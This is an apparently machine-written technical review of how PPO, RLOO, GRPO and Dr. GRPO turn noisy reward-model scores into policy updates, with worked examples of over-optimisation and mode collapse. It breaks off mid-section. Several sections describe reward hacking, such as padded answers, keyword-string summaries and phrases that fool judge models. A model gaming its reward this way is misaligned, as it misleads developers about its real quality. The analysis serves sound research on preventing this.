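# Reward-model noise and mode collapse in policy-gradient RLHF: relative rewards, clipping and value baselines

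## How policy-gradient RLHF turns scores into updates

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The language model is called the policy, the usual reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Here an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy defines a probability distribution over all the responses it could give to a prompt.

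The score is a proxy for the true reward, the quality that people want, which nobody can write down as a formula. Because the reward model learned from a finite set of comparisons, it will be wrong about some responses, and training uses its scores over thousands or millions of batches. So it matters a good deal how training turns a score into a change in the policy.

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual pipeline. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on prompts with mostly human-written answers, then train the reward model, then run reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning stage starts from the fine-tuned model and keeps a frozen copy of it, the reference model, for comparison.

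### What the reward model learns from pairs

An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt $x$ and picks one. Write $y_w$ for the winner, $y_l$ for the loser and $R(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$. The standard way to learn scores from such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and turns the gap between two scores into the probability of a preference. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write it as

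$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the choices that annotators made:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the winner scores 3 and the loser 2. The gap is 1, the predicted chance of this preference is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and the loss is about 0.31. Scores of 103 and 102 give the same loss because the gap is still 1. More generally, adding any number $c(x)$ to the scores of all responses to prompt $x$ leaves the loss unchanged, because $c(x)$ cancels in the subtraction. The loss therefore determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so it can't establish whether a 3 on a request for a poem is better than a 2 on a question about tax.

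The Bradley-Terry loss gives meaning to the size of the gap between two rewards as well as its sign. A gap of 1 means a 73% preference, and a gap of 2 means 88%. These sizes may not be reliable, however. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the formula comes from matching players in games, whereas preference data contains only sparse comparisons of a limited number of prompt-response pairs.

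### One prompt through the loop

For example, a prompt might ask for a summary of a news story. The policy samples four responses, A to D, and the reward model gives them ordinary, clearly separated scores of 4.6, 2.2, 1.4 and −0.2.

The policy gradient turns such scores into a change of the policy's weights $\theta$. In its usual form, which Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step, it reads

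$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the policy gives to token $y_t$ after the prompt and the tokens before it. Moving the weights along the gradient of its logarithm makes that token more likely. The advantage $A_t$ multiplies this gradient, so a positive advantage makes the token more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger one of either sign has a stronger effect. The reward model's score, including any error in it, enters the formula only through $A_t$.

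An advantage is a reward minus a baseline, a reference value for how good a response to this prompt should be. Without a baseline, the update would raise the probability of three of the four summaries, including the one that scored 1.4, which is below the average. If the reward model scored every response to this prompt 100 points higher, as the Bradley–Terry loss allows, the update would strongly push up all four, and the preference for A over D would emerge only over many samples. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled token leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes individual updates much less noisy.

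One more term belongs to the standard set-up. What RLHF maximises is the score less a penalty for drifting away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The reward model was trained on responses similar to the reference model's, so its scores are most reliable for such responses. Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial because the policy's text loses coherence without it. Developers who train on mathematics with an automatic answer-checker often drop the penalty, because a checker doesn't lose accuracy in the same way when the policy drifts.

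### Four ways to get the advantage

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the oldest of the four methods that matter here, and the one that early RLHF made standard. It trains a second network beside the policy, the critic or value model $V$, which looks at a half-finished response and predicts the reward still to come. The reward model scores only complete responses, so PPO books the score at the last token and gives every token a small KL penalty; call the resulting per-token reward $r_t$. The advantage then adds up the critic's step-by-step surprises:

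$$A_t^{\text{PPO}} = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(x, y_{\le t}) - V(x, y_{<t})$$

The critic's value is set to zero once the response has ended, and later rewards are not discounted, as is usual for language models. Each token gets its own advantage estimate, and the setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much that estimate relies on the critic. At $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is the reward that actually followed minus the critic's prediction.

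The other three methods do without a critic. They sample a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and let the group supply the baseline. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought into RLHF, compares each response with the mean of the others:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The stated reasons were practical. A critic is usually about as large as the policy and costs memory and computation to match, and it is hard to train one to be accurate at every token when the only score arrives at the last. GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation, the usual measure of spread:

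$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") is the proposal of Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They object that the division gives extra weight to prompts whose scores happen to lie close together, and they leave it out:

$$A_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

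They also remove the division by response length from GRPO's objective, which they blame for wrong answers growing longer.

For the four summaries the mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation is also 2.0, which gives:

| Response | Score | RLOO | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | +3.47 | +1.30 | +2.60 |
| B | 2.2 | +0.27 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| C | 1.4 | −0.80 | −0.30 | −0.60 |
| D | −0.2 | −2.93 | −1.10 | −2.20 |

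The standard deviation here divides the sum of squared deviations by $G-1$. Shen and colleagues divide by $G$, which would make it 1.73 and A's advantage 1.50. If all groups are the same size, the choice is harmless because it rescales every advantage by the same factor, but it can explain why two sets of published numbers don't match.

Within this one group, all three methods raise A and B and lower C and D, and in every column A's advantage is thirteen times B's. RLOO's figures are exactly $G/(G-1)$ times Dr. GRPO's, here four thirds, and Lambert shows that this holds for any group. Since the factor is the same for every prompt, a slightly different learning rate can compensate for it, and for most purposes RLOO and Dr. GRPO compute the same advantage. GRPO's factor is one over the group's standard deviation. It changes from prompt to prompt, growing as the scores get closer together, so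 no learning rate can compensate for it.

PPO has no column because its advantages depend on what the critic has learned. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and there is no KL penalty. If the critic predicts 2.0 for this prompt, response B starts out with an advantage of +0.2, the same as under Dr. GRPO. If the critic predicts 3.0, B starts out at −0.8, and training lowers the probability of a response that was better than average.

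### Clipping is a separate part

PPO is best known for another device, ratio clipping. Training often takes several gradient steps on one batch of responses, and the policy moves away from the version that wrote them, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. PPO tracks the ratio of new to old probability for each token, $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) / \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

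which takes away the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has changed by the proportion $\varepsilon$ in the direction the advantage calls for.

GRPO clips its updates as PPO does, although people sometimes say that only PPO does. The GRPO objective in *DeepSeekMath* has the same ratio, minimum and clip as PPO's. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also uses clipped GRPO, partly to align a general model with human preferences. Shen and colleagues compare the two objectives term by term and find that GRPO replaces the critic's advantage with the group's but keeps the ratio and the clipping rule. GRPO also keeps the KL penalty, but as a separate term of the objective, whereas PPO includes it in the reward. Dr. GRPO clips too. RLOO is perhaps the exception. In its original RLHF form, it treats the whole response as one action and does not clip, though Lambert notes that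 its advantage could be combined with PPO's clipping.

One can choose how to compute the advantage independently of how to limit the step. The experiments in *OR Else* (2026), for example, keep the group-relative advantage but replace the clipped loss. PPO and GRPO both use clipping, so if they behave differently under a faulty reward model, the presence of clipping cannot explain the difference, but PPO's critic might.

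### Three things called "relative"

Arguments about GRPO often say that it learns from a relative signal, or from rankings. The phrase can refer to three different things.

Rewards are relative partly because the reward model learns from annotators' comparisons of responses. This is true whichever algorithm later uses the reward model, so PPO with a Bradley–Terry reward model depends on comparisons as much as GRPO does.

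A group-relative advantage measures how a response's score compares with the scores of the other responses to the same prompt. It still depends on the sizes of the scores, which is why A's advantage is thirteen times B's. *DeepSeekMath* says this way of computing advantages "aligns well with the comparative nature" of reward models. The claim has some merit, because subtracting the group's mean exactly removes the arbitrary constant $c(x)$ that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves open, whereas a critic has to learn the constant and removes it only as accurately as it has learned it. But subtracting the mean does not correct errors in the gaps between scores.

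Then there are advantages that use rank alone. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, sort the group by score and hand out evenly spaced advantages from +2 for the best response to −2 for the worst:

$$A_i^{\text{rank}} = 2 - (\text{rank}_i - 1)\cdot\frac{4}{G-1}$$

The four summaries would get advantages of +2, +0.67, −0.67 and −2. A's advantage is now only three times B's, and it would still be +2 if the reward model had scored A at 46 instead of 4.6. Choi and colleagues reason that a model trained on comparisons is better at predicting which response wins than by how much. Standard GRPO, by contrast, rescales the scores and keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

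### Three ways for a run to go wrong

Over-optimisation is training past the point where the true reward starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. The policy has found responses that the reward model scores higher than people would, such as padded answers or confident flattery. "Reward hacking" is a common name for much the same thing. The training curve doesn't reveal the problem because it shows only the proxy reward. Detecting it requires a separate measure of quality, either human judges or, in many experiments, a gold reward model, which is a stronger model that stands in for the true reward and is kept out of training.

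Mode collapse happens when a policy concentrates on a few kinds of response even though many others would be acceptable. A collapsed model asked a hundred times for a short story may write nearly the same story each time, though that story can be quite good. Researchers usually measure collapse with entropy, which describes how spread out the policy's choices are and falls to zero when the policy always makes the same choice.

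In training instability the optimisation itself breaks down, and the problem is visible in the training curve. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports spikes in the loss and then in the size of the gradients, which grew worse with larger models and ended in what the paper calls "model collapse", where the model stopped working. This is different from mode collapse, in which the model still works but repeats itself.

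A run can show any of these problems without the others. It can over-optimise by padding its answers, even though the loss curve is smooth and the answers remain varied. It can settle on a single response that people do like best. It can also become unstable early, before the policy has found any flaw in the reward model. Fixing one problem may not fix the others. For instance, a rule that keeps each update small could prevent instability but still let the policy reach, over many updates, a response that exploits the reward model.

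### The claim

Several papers make parts of this claim. In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that normalising within small groups makes training unstable, and they interpret GRPO's behaviour in one experiment as a sign of reward hacking. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) cites several studies in which group normalisation amplifies small differences in reward. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) describes PPO's clipped objective as limiting the size of each update to keep training stable.

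The overall claim is that methods comparing responses within a group, especially GRPO, amplify the reward model's errors and make the policy's outputs alike. On this account, PPO limits the damage because its clipped objective restricts each update and its learned value baseline filters out noise in the scores.

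## Reward-model errors and what they do to the gradient

Whether GRPO amplifies a reward model's errors depends partly on the kind of error. Scores that are too high for some responses and too low for others, with no pattern, mostly slow training. If the scores are too high for every long response, the policy learns to write long responses, and sampling more responses doesn't correct this.

### Where the errors come from

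Annotators disagree about which of two answers is better, and sometimes they pick the wrong one by mistake. Random mistakes can shrink the gap a reward model learns between two scores without changing their order. Suppose the true gap is 2, so that careful annotators choose the better answer 88% of the time, and random mistakes flip 20% of all labels. The better answer then wins about 73% of the comparisons, and a reward model with plenty of data learns a gap of about 1, half the true value. When annotators really disagree, the reward model can learn a preference that none of them holds. If 60% always prefer the shorter answer and 40% always prefer the longer one, it learns a mild preference for shorter answers.

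In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons with 10% to 40% of the labels corrupted. Their model computes the score from non-negative features, pushes most of these towards zero, and treats both the features and their weights as uncertain. With 40% of the labels corrupted, it improved on an ordinary Bradley–Terry model by up to 16.7% and did about as well as an ordinary model trained with 10% to 20% corrupted. So part of the damage from bad labels comes from how the reward model fits them, and a better fit can undo that part before reinforcement learning starts.

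A shortage of comparisons can be worse than mislabelling. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three possible responses. Response 1 has a true reward of 1 and the other two have 0. The data contains 1,000 comparisons of responses 1 and 2, but only one of responses 1 and 3. Annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so response 3 wins that one comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, the loss $-\log\sigma(R_3 - R_1)$ keeps falling as the gap grows, so the best fit puts response 3 infinitely far above response 1. A policy trained on these scores for long enough ends up always giving response 3, even though its true reward is 0.

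Developers often stop training after one pass through the data, because the loss on unseen comparisons tends to rise after that. Zhu and colleagues explain why stopping early helps. If all scores start equal, one gradient step moves each score in proportion to the response's wins minus its losses. Response 1 has about 731 wins and 269 losses against response 2, plus one loss to response 3, for a net of about +461. Response 2 has a net of about −462 and response 3 has +1, so response 3's single lucky win no longer gives it the highest score.

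With more passes over the same data, the model starts to fit such accidents. Zhu and colleagues propose replacing the fixed labels with softer ones. After each pass, every label moves part of the way towards the reward model's current prediction, so the label for a rare comparison drifts towards 50–50 before the model can fit it. In their tests on reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters, ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes, while training with the softer labels continued to improve the model.

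Zhu and colleagues then trained policies with PPO against both kinds of reward model, measuring the true reward with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters. Although they used the ordinary reward model's best checkpoint, the true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps. With the smoothed reward model it kept rising. Improving the reward model therefore prevented over-optimisation here, which PPO alone had not done. They attribute the problem to random variation in the preference data, but allow that bias may also contribute.

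Another source of error appears only during reinforcement learning, as training moves the policy away from the responses that the reward model learned from. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using TL;DR, a task in which the policy summarises Reddit posts. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labels pairs of summaries from the starting model, a much smaller proxy reward model learns from those labels, and the policy trains against the proxy. At the end, the gold model judges how often the policy's summary beats a human-written one. No annotators take part, so the errors come from limited data, the proxy's small size and the policy's drift.

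With the one-billion-parameter language model Pythia 1B, Dr. GRPO finished with a win rate of 21.0%. Ono and colleagues also tried two changes to the proxy that left Dr. GRPO's advantage computation unchanged. Retraining the proxy every 100,000 samples to suit the policy's current responses raised the win rate to 57.6%. Increasing its training data fivefold from 116,000 comparisons raised the win rate to 63.3%. Both improved results come from single runs, but the gains are very large.

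### Random and systematic error in the gradient

To see what such errors do to training, write the reward model's score as the true reward plus an error, $\tilde r_i = r_i + e_i$. Suppose first that the error is random, so that it averages zero and has nothing to do with what the response is like. The advantage under Dr. GRPO becomes

$$\tilde A_i = A_i + (e_i - \bar e)$$

where $\bar e$ is the mean error in the group. The extra term averages zero, so the expected gradient is the same as it would be without errors. But individual updates vary more. If the errors have standard deviation $s$, the extra term has standard deviation $s\sqrt{1-1/G}$, and training needs more responses to find the same direction. The argument also works for RLOO. It fails for GRPO, because there the noisy scores also determine the number that GRPO divides by.

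If the four summaries' scores are the true rewards and we add normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the extra term has a standard deviation of 0.43. Summary B has a true advantage of +0.2, and the noise makes it negative about 32% of the time. Summary C, at −0.6, gets the wrong sign about 8% of the time, and A and D almost never do. Random noise therefore mostly causes sign errors for responses that are close to average, where a mistake does little harm.

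The calculation above is most reliable early in training, while the policy's responses are still varied. A reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time, so its errors are random only across different responses. If the policy keeps producing one response that the reward model overrates, the error is the same each time and never averages out.

Now suppose the error depends on a feature $f(y)$ of the response, such as its length, so that $\tilde r = r + k f(y)$. The expected gradient becomes

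$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[\tilde r] = \nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[r] + k\, \nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[f]$$

The second term is the same update one would use to train the policy to write longer responses. Using larger groups and batches makes the estimate of this term more precise but doesn't remove it, and subtracting the group's mean reward doesn't remove it either.

Duan and colleagues found an error of this kind in an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. They tested it on pairs in which the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score was 0.488, and the model picked the better response only 33.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With their own reward model, the correlation fell to 0.123, but a policy could still gain a little by writing more.

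### Right-or-wrong rewards with flipped labels

The effect of random errors is easiest to work out when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as in mathematics. Suppose the reward model accepts a wrong answer with probability $a$ and rejects a right answer with probability $b$, whatever else is true of the answer. The expected rewards are

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid \text{right}] = 1-b, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid \text{wrong}] = a$$

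and the gap between them, which would be 1 without errors, is $1-a-b$. If the policy answers correctly with probability $p$, the average reward is $a + (1-a-b)p$. Subtracting this baseline gives a right answer an expected advantage of $(1-a-b)(1-p)$ and a wrong answer one of $-(1-a-b)p$. Both are the error-free advantages multiplied by $1-a-b$.

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, Dr. GRPO's expected gradient therefore keeps its direction and 70% of its length. When $a + b = 1$, right and wrong answers are equally likely to get a reward, so the expected gradient is zero. When $a + b > 1$, the factor $1 - a - b$ is negative and training makes right answers rarer. With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.7$, for example, it is −0.3. A reward model that accepts 60% of wrong answers is still useful as long as it accepts more than 60% of right ones.

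*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proves this scaling result for Dr. GRPO. The paper assumes that $a+b$ is below 1, so it doesn't test the reversal, although the reversal follows from the formula. For GRPO it derives a further factor, the true standard deviation of the rewards divided by the noisy one, which differs between prompts. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, GRPO keeps about 70% of its gradient on a prompt the policy solves half the time, but about 45% on a prompt it solves 5% of the time.

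A larger learning rate can't make up for a shorter gradient, because the KL penalty doesn't shrink along with the reward. If noise multiplies the expected reward gap by 0.3, the target policy is the same as it would be with clean rewards and a KL penalty 3.3 times as strong. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that GRPO with a fixed penalty settles at a lower success rate under noise than without it, but still above the reference model's.

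*Noise-corrected GRPO* makes the broader claim in its abstract that group-based methods "inherently mitigate individual-level noise". The closest support is its proof that noisy training still improves on the reference model. The proof doesn't compare GRPO with PPO or any other method without groups, and it uses exact averages over the policy's responses, so group size plays no role. It is a good reason to think that GRPO can tolerate random flips, but it doesn't show whether GRPO handles them better than PPO.

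The correction that El Mansouri and colleagues propose begins by estimating $a$ and $b$. They take 20% of the training problems, damage half of the correct answers, for example by changing numbers, and count how often the reward model misjudges an answer. During training they replace each reward with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - a}{1-a-b}$$

which on average equals the true reward. For GRPO they also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without noise. Otherwise GRPO's division would cancel the correction.

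They first flipped correct rewards artificially on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, reached 74.33% accuracy with Dr. GRPO and clean rewards. With flips, its accuracy was:

| $a$ | $b$ | $1-a-b$ | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.11% | 71.78% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.40% | 71.17% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.92% | 70.58% |
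| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.21% | 68.31% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.38% | 56.34% |

Accuracy falls slowly at first. Even when the expected gradient has only 30% of its proper length, the uncorrected run loses about 12 points. The loss varies a lot between models. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the same flip rates of 0.3 and 0.4 lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy only from 52.76% to 52.56%, but lowered Qwen3-4B's from 52.24% to 24.87%.

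El Mansouri and colleagues then used real reward models, counting positive scores as 1 and negative scores as 0. The largest gain in mathematics was 6.7 points, from 52.52% to 59.21%, for Llama-3.2-1B with the reward model AceMath-7B-RM. The largest gain in programming was 1.5 points, from 9.01% to 10.50%, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs.

These gains may not come from removing noise. Under Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group's mean cancels the $a$ in the correction and leaves only the division by $1-a-b$. Since the experiments use the same two rates for every prompt, the corrected run is the uncorrected one with every advantage multiplied by a constant, which is 1.7 for AceMath. Dividing the KL penalty by 1.7 and multiplying the whole gradient by 1.7 would have the same effect. The correction doesn't identify which answers the reward model misjudged. The obvious control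 is an uncorrected run with a weaker KL penalty.

The results also seem to vary considerably from run to run. El Mansouri and colleagues show that in GRPO, correcting the rewards without adjusting the standard deviation should change nothing. Yet accuracy fell from 76.47% to 72.82% with one reward model and rose from 72.37% to 73.13% with another. The first difference is larger than several of the reported gains, though smaller than the 6.7-point gain. With artificial noise, Llama-3.2-1B once reached 71.04% after correction but only 65.69% with clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as a kind of regularisation, but chance could also explain the result.

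The flip rates don't predict which reward model will train the better policy. The factor $1-a-b$ is 0.59 for AceMath and 0.46 for the other mathematics reward model, so AceMath should provide the stronger signal. But without correction, both language models did worse with AceMath under Dr. GRPO, Llama-3.2-1B by 11 points. One likely reason is that real reward models' mistakes depend on what the answer looks like. El Mansouri and colleagues mention earlier work in which language models acting as judges accepted wrong solutions because of phrases such as "Let's solve this step by step." The flip-rate formula doesn't cover such errors, because the policy can learn to use these phrases.

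### When the advantage has the wrong sign

An error does the most direct damage when it changes the sign of an advantage, because that reverses the update. Suppose the reward model overrates summary D by 3 points because the summary is padded. The four scores are now 4.6, 2.2, 1.4 and 2.8, with a mean of 2.75. D's advantage under Dr. GRPO rises from −2.2 to +0.05. The reward model scored B correctly, but B's advantage falls from +0.2 to −0.55, because in a small group one bad score can move the mean enough to reverse the update for other responses.

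Ono and colleagues start from the assumption that flipped signs often cause reward hacking, and they look for advantages whose sign is fragile. A typical reward model has two parts: a language model that turns the response into a list of numbers, the feature vector $h$, and a final layer that computes the score as a weighted sum of those numbers. Ono and colleagues calculate how far the weights would have to move before a response's advantage changed sign. For Dr. GRPO the answer is

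$$\Delta_i = \frac{|A_i|}{\lVert h_i - \bar h \rVert}$$

where $\bar h$ is the group's mean feature vector. They call $\Delta_i$ the certified sign-preservation radius. It is small if the response scores close to the group's mean, or if its features are unusual, because a small change in the weights then moves its score a long way relative to the others.

Their method, SignCert-PO, assumes that the weights may be wrong by some amount $\tau$ and replaces each advantage with the worst value it could then have:

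$$\tilde A_i = \left(1 - \frac{\tau}{\Delta_i}\right) A_i$$

If summaries A and B are both at a distance of 2 from the mean features, their radii are 1.3 and 0.1. With $\tau = 0.13$, A's advantage is multiplied by 0.9 and B's by −0.3, so B's small positive advantage becomes a very small negative one. SignCert-PO chooses $\tau$ for each batch so that a set share of responses, between 10% and 50% in the experiments, has a radius smaller than $\tau$. The updates for those responses reverse, while the others shrink but keep their sign.

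On TL;DR with Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO finished with a win rate of 60.0%, compared with 21.0% for Dr. GRPO. Ono and colleagues also measured how often the proxy and gold models agreed on which of two responses from the current policy was better. Under Dr. GRPO, agreement fell towards chance (50%) as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the share of advantages with the wrong sign rose. Under SignCert-PO, agreement stayed at around 60%, which isn't high but was apparently enough to avoid the collapse.

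Dr. GRPO's run is a clear case of over-optimisation. The proxy reward kept rising while the win rate climbed from 15.7% to a peak of 55.8% and then fell to 21.0%. In one example from the end of training, the summary had become a string of keywords separated by slashes. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so a policy can over-optimise this badly without that division. Stopping at the peak would have closed most of the gap to SignCert-PO, which peaked at 62.1%, but finding the peak requires the gold model.

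Most of SignCert-PO's improvement in the language-model experiments came from discounting responses that scored close to the group's mean. A simpler version that ignores the responses' features reached 54.3%. The features differed little between the responses that SignCert-PO discounted and those it didn't, and the size of the advantage mattered far more. In Ono and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, the overrated responses have large advantages and unusual features, so only the features can identify them.

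Another method in the comparison trains three reward models and lowers a response's score when they disagree. It reached only 6.1%, which is worse than the policy before any reinforcement learning. Ono and colleagues cite earlier findings that such ensembles fail when all the members share a mistake. Averaging can remove only the errors that differ between reward models.

SignCert-PO doesn't always beat other methods. On the same task with Qwen2.5 1.5B, it reached 66.0%, against 66.9% for Dr. GRPO and 78.3% for BSPO, which keeps the policy to responses the starting model could plausibly have written. With larger models its advantage over Dr. GRPO was small, such as 91.2% against 89.9% for Qwen2.5 3B. When the Pythia proxy had overfitted to twenty times the usual amount of preference data, SignCert-PO reached 56.1% at its best setting, against 64.1% for Dr. GRPO. With a very weak KL penalty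 of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed under both methods. Ono and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its win rate under the gold model, which developers don't have outside such an experiment.

### Errors that do no harm

Some wrong scores make no difference to training, and a few improve it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, divide reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones according to how they affect the growth of the true reward. They analyse a simple policy in which each response $y$ has its own adjustable parameter, which sets how likely the response is. The policy gradient changes that parameter at the rate

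$$\pi(y)\,A(y)$$

so a response's current probability matters as much as its advantage.

An error is usually benign if the response would score below the policy's average with or without it. For example, training makes a terrible answer less likely whether it gets −3 or the −1 it deserves. An error on a response that the policy almost never gives is also benign, because $\pi(y)$ is close to zero. Shang and colleagues prove this even for exact gradients, which account for every possible response. But their guarantee weakens quickly as training gets longer, and for a long run it requires the response to be extremely rare at the start. It doesn't rule out a rare, overrated response eventually taking over.

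The beneficial errors involve mediocre responses. In one simulation, the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. Suppose the policy starts by giving the best response 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time. The average reward is −0.62, so the two advantages are 1.62 and 1.42. Multiplying each advantage by the response's probability gives a push of 0.016 for the best response and 0.284 for the mediocre one, which is about 18 times larger. The policy soon gives the mediocre response nearly every time. By then the average reward is close to 0.8, so the best response has an advantage of only 0.2. Its probability is also tiny, so the policy takes a very long time to switch to it.

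If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 as well, that response's advantage is negative from the start and the policy moves directly toward the best response. Shang and colleagues prove that the time this saves can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start. But if the mediocre response shares features with the best one, learning the mediocre response can help the policy learn the best one.

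A reward model might overrate a common bad response but still score the best response highest. This error is easy to overlook, but the same mechanism can keep the policy stuck on the bad response for a long time.

Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect in a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained with GRPO on prompts that each contained two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a full point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier for the model at first, the half-point reward could lead it to learn only that one, while the stricter reward led it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases of unequal difficulty where the half-point reward worked and the stricter one failed.

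If errors differ this much in their effects, counting them should be a poor way to choose a reward model. To test this, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with RLOO against 13 reward models, with another as the gold model. They compared ordinary ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons that a reward model gets right, with a version that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse response still scores below the policy's current average. The adjusted measure usually predicted the rise in gold reward better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The theory behind the adjustment assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler policy than a language model, so it may well miss some of the errors that matter.

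## How dividing by a group's spread enlarges small errors

Under GRPO, an error of 0.01 in a score can move the policy as far as an error of 1, because GRPO divides each score's deviation from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Under Dr. GRPO, which omits that division, an error of 0.01 is usually too small to matter. Suppose a reward model scores four responses at 1.99, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.01. The mean is 2.00 and the standard deviation is about 0.0082, so the GRPO advantages are −1.22, 0, 0 and +1.22. Scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3 give the same advantages, because the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation are both 100 times larger.

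By the Bradley–Terry formula, the best response in the second group would beat the worst in 88% of comparisons. In the first group it would win only 50.5%, so the gap in reward may be nothing but noise in the reward model. Dr. GRPO preserves this difference between the groups, with advantages of ±1 in the second and ±0.01 in the first, while GRPO gives both groups advantages of the same size.

The squares of GRPO's advantages add up to $G-1$ however close a group's scores are, unless all the scores are equal, in which case the advantages are all zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) Such ties are common with a right-or-wrong checker. A reward model almost never gives two different responses exactly the same score, so even a group of equally good answers gets a full-sized update.

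### Noise in the general case

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, split each score, as before, into a true utility $f_i$ and noise, whose variance is $\tau^2$. If the noise is unrelated to the utility, the variance of the scores in a group is roughly

$$\sigma_r^2 \approx \mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2$$

After GRPO's division the advantages have a variance of one, and the share of it that comes from noise is

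$$\frac{\tau^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2}$$

Noise makes up a small share of the update when the responses differ a lot in quality, and nearly all of it when they are about equally good.

The division doesn't make the mixture of signal and noise within a group any worse, because it multiplies both by the same number. The harm comes from how much weight each prompt gets. Take two prompts with noise of standard deviation 0.2. The true utilities have a standard deviation of 2 on the first prompt and 0.1 on the second:

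| | Signal variance, undivided | Noise variance, undivided | Signal variance, divided | Noise variance, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 4.00 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Second prompt | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Dividing by each group's spread raises noise from about 2% to about 40% of the total variance of the advantages. After the division, nearly all of the noise comes from the second prompt, where the reward model can hardly distinguish the responses.

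Leaving out the division doesn't make the second prompt informative. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, prove a lower bound on the noise in a gradient estimated from $G$ responses with undivided advantages:

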